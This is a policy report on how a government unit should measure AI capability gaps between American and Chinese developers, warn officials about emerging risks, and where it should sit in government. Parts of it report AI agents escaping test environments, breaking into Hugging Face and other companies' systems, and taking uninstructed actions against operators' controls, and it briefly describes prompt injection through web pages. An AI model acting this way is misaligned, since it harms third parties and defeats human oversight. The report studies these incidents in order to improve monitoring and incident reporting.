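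The actual scores fit this description only loosely. The two models tied on one mathematics contest but were 39 points apart on the hacking puzzles, so one was not better by a constant multiple everywhere. *Models*, a textbook chapter on these methods from Stanford AIMS Lab, lists multidimensionality, the possibility that a test draws on several abilities, as a caveat. CAISI chose the simplest version of the theory, with one ability per model, because it was easy to use and predicted results well. That is reasonable for a headline score, but a bank worried about cyberattacks needs the cyber result on its own. By July CAISI was fitting a separate scale for cyber.

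The size of the gap also depends on how much each test counts. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. By a rough calculation from the table, the average gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 is 20 percentage points with that weighting, and 14 if all nine benchmarks count equally. CAISI's weighting gives a larger gap because cyber and abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek did badly, have one test each, while three mathematics contests on which it did well share a single domain's weight. CAISI's choice is easy to defend, since three similar contests shouldn't make up a third of the result.

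### From a score to eight months

To get a lag, CAISI plots each leading model's ability against its release date and looks for the time when the American leaders had the ability that DeepSeek V4 has now. That was August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, about eight months earlier. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the same kind of calculation as

lag = D − T

where D is the release date of the follower's model and T is the earliest date on which any of the leaders' models scored at least as high. CAISI also draws a straight trend line through each country's best models, and the American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

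The published margin of error understates the uncertainty in this estimate. DeepSeek V4's score is 800 ± 28 points. The American frontier rose by roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or 54 a month, so 28 points is about two weeks of progress. That margin covers only the uncertainty about DeepSeek's ability on these tests. It leaves out a much larger source of doubt, which is that other tests might have given a different answer.

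Another limit of the lag is that it measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The minister would rather know how long the follower will take to reach today's leader, and the two are the same only if both sides keep their pace. In June 2026, by yaroslavvb's calculation, the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a GPT model that was only 3.4 months old. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The minister can't work out from the 3.4-month lag how long Z.ai will need to gain the other nine points.

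### Two months, four months or eight?

DeepSeek's published results showed V4 to be about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But on CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4, with three times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its report, and any developer has reason to publish the ones where its model does well. Z.ai similarly placed its later model, GLM-5.2, between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, and CAISI then found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on the private PortBench.

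Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch also combines many benchmarks into one index, but it sorts models by whether the public can download them, whereas CAISI sorts them by country. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap, but they aren't identical. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which the company offers only as an online service, is closed in Epoch's comparison and Chinese in CAISI's. Epoch's figure is also an average over several months, while CAISI's eight-month figure came from one model.

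The confidence intervals Epoch publishes are wide. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models. Much of that uncertainty probably affects all the models alike, so their order is more certain than the intervals suggest. Eight points is also about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Points and months therefore don't convert at a fixed rate, and a unit should report both.

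In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open-weight Chinese models were four to seven months behind closed frontier models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that UK AISI compared models including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 with earlier closed models, and that it put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI found in July that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, matched December's GPT-5.2 overall and February's Opus 4.6 in cyber, which suggests a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more recent findings that put the lag at about seven months on a furniture assembly test and six to seven months on cyber.

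| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, as CAISI reads its data | DeepSeek V4 and American models, on DeepSeek's chosen tests | about 2 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and best closed models, average since January | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026, as NDTV reported it | Leading Chinese open models and closed frontier models | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, cyber only | about 4 months |
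| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models, overall | about 8 months |

Some of the spread in estimates comes from whether the tests are public or private. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap. Testers often rent an open model from an outside hosting company so that the developer never sees the questions, and a poor host may make the model look worse than it is. CAISI avoided this problem by hosting the model itself.

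Writers can also choose the unit of measurement that suits their story. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, put the gap in October at around 3%, the lowest on record. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites another index, on which the best American model scored 65 points and the best Chinese one 47, or 28% lower, and suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. It is easy to find a small percentage gap even when the lag is long. On two of CAISI's three mathematics contests, DeepSeek V4 was only 3 points behind GPT-5.5, but its overall lag was eight months.

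The unit can honestly give the minister a range of four to eight months, with a note on what each end measures. It should leave out the two-month figure because the developer that is behind chose the tests.

### Did CAISI choose tests that suit American models?

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which wants American companies to win. The announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates". Readers may therefore wonder how CAISI chose its tests. The Decoder wrote in *China is falling behind in the AI race* that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It compared CAISI's chart, which shows a widening gap between American and Chinese models, with an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, which shows a roughly constant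 one. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) also concludes that the gap is narrower than benchmarks suggest.

CAISI says it committed to its suite of tests beforehand and did not select benchmarks by their results. This prevents the crudest form of cheating, in which an analyst runs thirty tests and publishes only the nine that favor her side, but it doesn't show that the suite was fair. CAISI already knew from the September evaluation that DeepSeek's models were furthest behind in software and cyber, so a suite with plenty of both could be expected to show a large gap. That doesn't make the suite wrong, because cyber is one of the risks CAISI exists to address, and one country's weakness in it is a poor reason to leave it out.

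CAISI's result is fairly easy to check because it published the score on every benchmark, so a critic who dislikes the weights can apply others. The private tests are harder to check, since outsiders have to trust CAISI's account of PortBench, and publishing the questions would spoil the test. A unit could reduce the problem by announcing its tests and weights before the next model comes out and letting an outside body inspect the private tests.

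Changing the test suite can also distort comparisons over time, a problem that has had less attention. Between May and July, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, and added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on the software behind the Chrome browser. China's estimated lag went from about eight months for DeepSeek V4 to about six for GLM-5.2. China may have gained two months, or the change of tests may have reduced the measured lag, and readers can't tell which from the two headline figures. A unit should rescore the older models on the new suite before it announces a trend.

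### The test set-up

On tasks that take many steps, performance depends on the scaffold as much as on the model, according to Stanford AIMS Lab. Suppose a unit tests one model twice on the same tasks. The model scores 60% with the unit's standard scaffolding, which is the same for every company's models, and 95% with scaffolding its developer built for it. This hypothetical 35-point difference would be almost as large as the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 on the hacking puzzles.

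The 60% score is fairer for a ranking, because the 95% mixes the model's ability with the developer's skill at building tools around it. But a criminal or a foreign intelligence service will use the best tools it can get, so the 95% is closer to what matters for judging danger. A unit that does both ranking and risk assessment needs to run both tests and keep the results separate.

Even identical conditions can favor one model, because the scaffold may happen to suit it. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in scaffolding, instructions and token budgets. In July it ran the mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai that specifies only how to lay out the answer, and reported that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

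CAISI ran its July capability tests on American models with the companies' outer layer of safeguards switched off, because a refusal can hide what a model is able to do. The models kept any tendency to refuse that they had learned in training.

Even then, repeated tests give slightly different results. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report. About two weeks later, it scored 24% in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The difference is nearly three times the standard error CAISI had reported. A unit that recorded its test settings could find the cause of such a difference.

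### Outgrown tests and missing models

A test can't separate good models once they all score close to 100%. By July the mathematics contests had reached that point. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on one and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95%, a difference well within the margin of error. But on ExploitBench, Mythos captured 57% of the available goals and GLM-5.2 captured 21%. As long as tests like the mathematics contests keep their weight in an average, they make developers who are behind look closer to the leader than they are.

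Harder replacements bring other difficulties, as the joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, UK AISI and CAISI could run only a few tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, and gave the estimate a wider confidence interval than those of the other models. They also tested it on a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

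How far Kimi K3 trails the best models depends on the measure. On average, it reached step 17 of the attack and the best American models reached step 28.5, so it got 60% as far. But it completed the whole attack in only one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two strongest models. On ExploitBench, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, an ability the best models gained on about 20 of the 41 tasks. Completed attacks are the better guide for warning about danger, because an attacker who stops at step 17 has usually not achieved their goal.

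The chart behind the eight-month figure covers only publicly released models. Mythos was already in the news when CAISI published in May, but it isn't in that month's table. In July's table, it leads GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57% to 41%. A unit that tests only released models can therefore name the wrong leader and misjudge the lag. For better figures, a unit needs access to unreleased models, which depends on the developers' consent or on the law.

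### Comparing more than models

Suppose the unit solves these problems and finds that one developer leads by six months. The minister may still want to know whether the lead will last and whether it benefits the developer, which test scores don't show.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a way to widen the comparison. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, spent nearly two years on a framework for assessing how America compares with other nations in AI. It has four steps:

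1. Choose the outcome that matters, such as higher productivity, national security or influence over technical standards.
2. Pick indicators, which GAO divides into drivers, meaning conditions that cause or enable the outcome, and signals, meaning marks of progress towards it.
3. Collect and analyse the data.
4. Work out policy options and write the final product.

GAO groups the indicators under science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy. There are well over a hundred, from supercomputers to the gender gap in internet access, so analysts first define the outcome they want to assess and use it to decide which indicators to leave out. In GAO's example, policymakers want to help companies export AI. The analysts narrow this to influence over global standards, find from the literature that technical expertise, collaboration and market influence matter for it, and choose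 indicators of those three factors. They would have chosen different indicators if the policymakers' concern had been national security.

The paper's most useful idea for a monitoring unit is to separate drivers from signals. A benchmark score is a signal, which arrives after the work is done. Computing power is a driver, and changes in it can show up much earlier. Tom's Hardware reports, citing Reuters, that Z.ai allegedly delayed its releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. An analyst tracking rented computing power in Asia might have foreseen the growing Chinese lag before any test showed it.

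Adoption can also point the other way from capability. JPMorganChase describes two bets: America is trying to build the most capable models, and China is trying to spread cheap and good-enough ones through its economy and abroad. If the second bet pays, a country could be eight months behind for years and still supply much of the world. (The bank's scorecard covers seven dimensions, including hardware, energy and finance, and rests on its authors' judgement, as they say themselves.)

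CAISI already tracks downloads and prices. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's earlier R1. To compare prices, it matches a Chinese model with an American one of similar ability and adds up the cost of running each on the tasks that both solve. In September 2025 the American model was 35% cheaper on average. By May 2026 DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, a reversal that a unit measuring only the capability lag would have missed.

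GAO built its framework to compare nations and says that it doesn't measure changes in particular organisations' software or hardware. A unit that compares companies would have to translate it, perhaps like this:

| GAO's group | Indicator for a country | Possible counterpart for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Computing capacity | Chips that the company owns or rents |
| Human capital | Number of AI researchers | Researchers hired from rivals and lost to them |
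| Governance | Laws and policies on AI | Security rules, and how well staff follow them |
| Economy | Investment in AI | Money raised, revenue and paying customers |

The right-hand column is harder to fill than the middle one. National statistics offices publish figures on research spending and graduates every year, but none publishes how many chips a company has set aside for its next model. The unit could estimate some of the missing figures from financial filings and satellite images of data centres. It should list these estimates beside the model scores rather than combine them into one index, because a developer with weak models and many chips calls for a different response from one with strong models and few chips.

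## How should it spot an emerging risk and warn the people who must act?

The minister also asked what has become dangerous since last quarter. A ranking of developers can't show that, and a quarterly report may come too late, so the unit needs to send her an alert. The history of surprise attacks suggests that this will be hard, because governments have often had the evidence they needed and still failed to act on it.

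### Pearl Harbor had plenty of warning

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who worked with RAND, studied the Japanese attack of December 1941 in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and officials in Washington expected war soon. Wohlstetter called evidence that pointed to the real attack "signals" and evidence that pointed elsewhere or nowhere "noise". There was far more noise than signals before the attack, including reports that pointed to Soviet territory or South-East Asia. Analysts could not easily tell which reports mattered until after the attack.

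The warnings that did go out also failed. On 27 November the War Department told Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, that hostile action was possible at any moment. Short thought the danger was sabotage, so he parked his aircraft close together where guards could watch them, which made them easy to bomb. He reported to Washington that he had prepared against sabotage, and nobody corrected him. A last warning, sent by commercial telegraph on the morning of the attack, reached him hours after the bombing began.

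In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the worst mistakes in famous intelligence failures usually came from the decision-makers who received warnings, less often from analysts, and seldom from collectors. Leaders can have sensible reasons to ignore a warning, such as ambiguous evidence, the cost of preparing, and earlier false alarms. In the spring of 1973, Israel called up reserves at great expense when Egypt seemed about to attack, but no attack came. Israeli leaders hesitated when they saw similar signs in October, and Egypt attacked.

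Betts thought that reforms could make such failures rarer but couldn't eliminate them, because every reform has drawbacks. For example, an analyst who always assumes the worst will never miss an attack, but her readers will stop taking her warnings seriously.

### From indicator to response

A unit can still guard against particular mistakes. Suppose it wants to warn of models that could carry out a serious cyberattack on their own. It would take six steps:

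1. Choose indicators. These should change before the harm occurs. One might be the length of hacking task that a model can finish.
2. Set thresholds beforehand. The unit writes down which result leads to which action. For example, a model that finishes eight-hour hacking tasks four times in five might require a warning to the national cyber agency. Once the result is in, a developer with a launch date has every reason to argue that the threshold should have been higher.
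3. Test the model, before release if possible, and keep the settings along with the score.
4. Judge confidence. The unit estimates how likely the danger is and separately describes how good the evidence is.
5. Address the alert to a named official, with the action it calls for and a date for a reply.
6. Record the response, and check that it fits the danger. Somebody in Washington should have read Short's reply and told him to spread out his aircraft.

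Numerical probabilities help with the fourth step. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates, found that colleagues who had agreed to write "serious possibility" in a 1951 paper had meant anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

The second step depends on somebody having planned the action. In the CNAS report *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) recommend that the American government draw up contingency plans for AI risks so that it can act faster when one appears. They think waiting for full evidence would be a mistake for many AI risks, because defences take time to build, though they accept that policies shouldn't rest on speculative fears alone.

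### Why most alarms may be false

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose a unit screens 60 models in a year, and 3 of them really do cross a danger threshold. The test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On average, the year goes like this:

| | Dangerous models | Other models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2.7 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
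| Not flagged | 0.3 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| Total | 3 | 57 | 60 |

If the unit sends an alert for every flag, the share of correct alerts is

2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 5.7) ≈ 32%

About two alerts in three are wrong, even though the test is right 90% of the time about any given model. There are 19 harmless models for every dangerous one, so the 10% of harmless models that are flagged by mistake outnumber the dangerous models that are flagged correctly. A flag still raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 32%, and a pass lowers it to about 0.6%.

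The unit can move the threshold or add a second check. The accuracy figures below for stricter and looser thresholds are invented to illustrate a real trade-off.

| Rule | Alerts a year | Share correct | Dangerous models missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 8.4 | 32% | 0.3 |
| Looser threshold (catches 98%, wrongly flags 25%) | 17.2 | 17% | 0.06 |
| Stricter threshold (catches 70%, wrongly flags 2%) | 3.2 | 65% | 0.9 |
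| Original test, then an equally accurate second check | 3.0 | 81% | 0.57 |

In this example the second check works better than the stricter threshold because it produces about as many alerts, more of them are right, and the unit misses fewer dangerous models. It also adds fairly little work, since the unit runs it on only eight or nine models a year.

The 81% figure depends on the two tests making their mistakes independently. If the unit reruns the same questions with the same scaffolding, a harmless model that triggered a false alarm will probably trigger it again. A better second check would use different tasks, or have biologists or security specialists examine what the model produced.

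The response should also depend on the chance that the alert is right. If that chance is 32%, an action is worth taking when the harm it would prevent is more than about three times the harm and expense it would cause. A phone call to the developer easily meets that standard, but delaying a product that hospitals are waiting for might not, at least until the second check is done.

These percentages also change as models improve. If 12 of next year's 60 models are dangerous, 69% of the original test's alerts will be right. An official who has learned to dismiss alerts would then be dismissing mostly right ones, so the unit should update its estimate and tell her when it changes.

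### UK AISI's trend kept speeding up

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes a working indicator of this kind. The institute gives models hacking tasks and records how long each would take a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's successes to calculate the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

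In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. It then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both did substantially better than either trend predicted.

A rough calculation shows how much the revisions matter to a planner. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is a 30-fold increase, or about 4.9 doublings. Counting from Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025:

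- at eight months per doubling, 4.9 × 8 ≈ 39 months, so models reach eight-hour tasks around the end of 2028;
- at 4.7 months per doubling, 4.9 × 4.7 ≈ 23 months, so they reach them around August 2027.

By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 had done so on five. Six tasks are a small sample, so the exact dates are uncertain. But a government that had planned its defences around the November estimate would have been more than two years late.

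UK AISI checked its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is a good way to check whether one unusual model distorted the past trend, but it can't show whether the next model will follow that trend. UK AISI warns that its curve isn't a prediction.

The new models are also too capable for the test to measure fully. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so it can't show how much longer a task the models could complete. UK AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because, without the limit, the models succeed so often that it can't calculate a length at all. The limit makes the results understate what the models can do. A warning unit needs harder tests ready before the current ones become too easy, because otherwise its indicator will stop working as the danger grows.

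UK AISI has two such tests, simulated company networks like the one it used for Kimi K3. The networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts inside, so a real company would be harder to attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of them in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. An earlier version had done worse. A unit that tests each named model once could miss an improvement like this, so its thresholds should apply to new versions too.

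### Did measurement or delivery fail over Mythos?

UK AISI passes its findings to government and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for businesses. According to IFP, the United States had no comparable route when Mythos appeared. Policymakers rarely got briefings, and the ones they got tended to be "high-level and sanitized". Public information about frontier AI circulated among experts but seldom reached the agencies.

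Measurement did fail in part. UK AISI got the direction right but underestimated the speed. It describes its faster February estimate as internal, so that estimate probably influenced planning elsewhere less than it could have. Anyone relying on the eight-month figure had reason to think there was time.

Delivery seems to have failed more badly. Besides the long warning that IFP describes, Egan and colleagues had called for contingency plans, updated response guides and joint exercises in November 2025, months before Mythos. An agency that had prepared for the wrong date would at least have had a plan. A poor forecast also can't explain why CISA, the critical-infrastructure agency, had to wait so long for access after the release, when nobody needed a forecast anymore.

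The extra money IFP wants for CAISI would pay for better measurement and better briefings, and the episode is stronger evidence for the briefings. A cheaper remedy would be to agree in advance which agencies get access to a dangerous new model on the first day, and who the contact is in each agency.

Another remedy is the information-sharing centre that the White House planned in 2025. As IFP describes it, banks, utilities and similar companies would report AI-enabled attacks and weaknesses, and the centre would warn the others so they could fix their own systems. Egan and colleagues want AI companies to take part as well, which makes sense because AI companies may know about a weakness before any bank does.

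### The EU's qualified alert

EU law lets a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, appointed by the European Commission in June 2026, send the EU AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose AI model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can do so when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the AI Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

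Under *Article 90* of the Act, the alert must name a point of contact at the company, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it thinks relevant, including information it gathered itself.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Panel members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a simple majority (31 of the 60) must approve it. They send it through a secure channel, where they can later correct or withdraw it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act or to close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start once the panel has supplied it.

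The Commission may then demand information from the company, evaluate the model or request measures to reduce the risk, after informing the board that represents the member states. It can also designate the model as posing systemic risk, which gives the company further duties. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the Act's preamble, states that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 states only that the Commission "may" use its powers.

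In some ways this is a better design than a memo to a minister, because the alert has a fixed addressee, a deadline and a recorded outcome. But the Act sets no measurable threshold for a concrete risk, and the panel doesn't have to say how confident it is. Access to evidence is also restricted. When the Commission obtains confidential information at the panel's request, only the member leading the task and the appointed contributors, normally two, may see it. Most of the 31 who vote for an alert would therefore have to trust their colleagues' account of the evidence.

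The panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of the panel's work dated 25 November 2026, mentions none. The panel may still have issued one without it being made public, because the regulation doesn't expressly require the panel's secretariat to publish alerts.

In the autumn the panel also helped to write the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. The companies had to describe every such case, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since.

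An alert might have added little here, because both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The panel's power to issue alerts matters most when the AI Office hasn't noticed a danger or would prefer not to pursue it.

The panel may also be slow. In July an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a small-business association that complained about Europe's silence. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, more than two months after the break-in.

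### Incidents and near-misses

Tests show what a model can do under controlled conditions. Incidents show what happens when a company's controls fail, and a unit can use them as another indicator. In October 2026 NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, because the Trump administration now uses that term for AI. The National Law Review reports their two main definitions:

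- An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, where those exist to define the task or ensure human oversight.
- An "SI control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but made one reasonably foreseeable or imminent.

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent testing software on a closed network finds a gap and breaks into an outside company's server, that is an incident. If a monitor stops the agent just before it gets through the gap, that is a near-miss. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition even if the damage is the same.

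TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls this exclusion a blind spot. The distinction helps researchers measure how often agents exceed their orders unprompted, but a unit that warns banks needs to count both kinds of incident, because a bank loses its data either way.

The agencies ask a company to notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised, including third parties that were only a route to the final target. The company should also meet its existing legal duties, such as reporting cyber incidents to CISA. It should then voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses, and explain what the agent did without permission and why. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should share details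 with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

"As early as feasible" sets no fixed deadline. The TechRadar piece reports that a false tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. By UK AISI's February estimate, four months is most of the time that AI hacking ability takes to double. The victims may also have lost the evidence by then, since many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. A bill in the US Senate would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

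Counts of reported incidents are hard to interpret. The same writer estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October, and that the real number is most likely over 80. If companies report twice as many near-misses next year, agents may have become more dangerous, companies may have become more honest, or they may be running more agents. To tell these explanations apart, a unit needs to ask each company how many agent runs it made and how it looked for trouble.

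NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates continuous sharing of safety knowledge from formal notification to a designated authority. Near-misses mostly suit continuous sharing, because patterns can emerge over months, while a serious incident calls for immediate notification. Even then, the notice may arrive after the damage. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from NIST workshop participants that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Stopping an agent is therefore mainly the company's job, and the unit's alert is for whoever might be hit next.

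### Do frequent alerts do more harm than good?

Developers can fairly object to a system like this. The single test above would trigger alerts for about six harmless models a year. A company might lose customers or miss a launch date over a result that a second test would have overturned, and it might then stop giving the unit access to its models. Officials would learn that most alerts are false alarms, as Israel's leaders did in 1973.

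The objection is strong against public alerts based on one test, but a flag can begin as a private call to the developer, which may know of a fault in the test, while the unit arranges a second check. Only confirmed results would go to the official as alerts, and only those that the public can act on would be published. In the worked example, that means eight or nine calls and three alerts a year. The developer should not be able to delay the second check, and the official should be able to see the list of calls. Otherwise, the private stage could be used to hide bad news.

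Egan and colleagues offer companies a reason to tolerate some false alarms. One AI catastrophe could turn the public against the whole industry, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power for decades. This is a good argument for the industry, but it won't help a company whose launch is delayed by a month while its rival's goes ahead. The unit can at least hold every company to the same thresholds and correct a mistaken alert as prominently as it sent it.

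The unit should tell officials how often its past alerts were right, so that they keep listening after a false alarm. An official who expects one alert in three to be right has less reason to feel misled when the other two are wrong. She should also choose, before the year begins, how many false alarms she will accept, and the unit should show her how many dangerous models it would expect to miss under each choice. In the example, a single test produces nearly six false alarms a year and misses a dangerous model about once every three years. With the second check, there is about one false alarm and one missed model every two years.

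## Where in government should it sit, and to whom should it report?

An alert is useful only if it reaches an official who can act on it, and that depends a good deal on where the unit sits. In autumn 2026, for example, the White House began to direct some of the senior staff of CAISI, according to press reports, though CAISI has been part of the Commerce Department since it was founded. A White House official said the change was meant to bring CAISI closer to decisions about AI, but critics fear for its independence.

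### Five possible homes

The unit could sit in a standards agency, a ministry, the head of government's office, the intelligence or defence services, or an independent body. The ratings below are rough judgements, and a good director or a bad law could change any of them.

| Place | Access to leaders | Technical trust | Company cooperation | Protection from pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards agency | Weak | Strong | Strong, because it can't fine anyone | Moderate, depends on its parent ministry |
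| Ministry | Good with its own minister | Depends on whom it hires | Mixed, because the ministry has other business with companies | Weak |
| Head of government's office | Best | Weak | Easy to start, hard to keep through a change of government | Weakest |
| Intelligence or defence | Good on security | Strong on cyber, but outsiders can't check | Mixed | Weak against the executive |
| Independent body | Weakest | Potentially strong | Weak unless the law requires it | Best |

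NIST, CAISI's parent, is the US government's standards agency. Its scientists specialise in measurement and don't regulate AI companies, so a developer can show them an unreleased model without handing evidence to a regulator. But NIST is a long way from the president. A warning from CAISI would ordinarily go through the director of NIST, the Commerce Secretary and a White House adviser. Suppose each of them passes on an unwelcome warning nine times in ten. The share that reaches the president is

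0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

If the unit may also write directly to the president's chief of staff, and this second route works only half the time, the share rises to

1 − (0.27 × 0.5) ≈ 86%

These numbers are invented, and the gain is smaller if the same person can block both routes. But giving a unit the right to write directly takes almost no resources, and it can have that right wherever it sits in government.

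If the unit sits in a ministry, a minister can represent it in cabinet, but that minister also has other interests. The US Commerce Department, for example, both promotes American business and controls exports. In June 2026 it temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon (Financial Express, *Who is Arvind Raman?*, 2026). Anthropic was also one of the developers working with CAISI, which is part of the department. A company in that position may hesitate to tell one part of the department about weaknesses in its next model while another part is restricting its exports.

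The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also licenses sales of advanced chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. CAISI's estimate of how far China lags in AI bears on whether such sales are wise, so the Commerce Secretary has a stake in what CAISI finds.

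A unit in the head of government's office would be close to the people who decide. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) reports that some people think a move towards the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. But staff in such offices often leave with the president they served, and presidents usually resist letting Congress question their close advisers. Companies can also put pressure on the office in person. In November Trump lobbied Nvidia's board directly to reinstate its chief executive, who had just resigned, and the board did so. An executive with such support could complain to the president about an unfavourable finding.

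Intelligence and defence agencies have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they know what foreign spies are doing. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that American intelligence agencies have sought a greater role in evaluating models. But some of these agencies have mixed motives. The NSA, for example, protects American government networks and also breaks into foreign ones. A model that finds unknown software flaws could endanger the networks it protects but help it break into others, so the NSA may not want to tell software makers about every flaw. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter brings secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

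An independent body would be freest to report bad news, but it would also be easier for leaders to ignore. Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, out of the Transportation Department in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department. The board can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, but it publishes them, and the Secretary of Transportation has to reply within 90 days. A unit that monitors AI could have the same right to a reply, which would make it harder to ignore. The board also has the legal power to demand evidence, whereas the Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit what private evaluators see and stop using them.

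### CAISI's history, from safety institute to "super intelligence"

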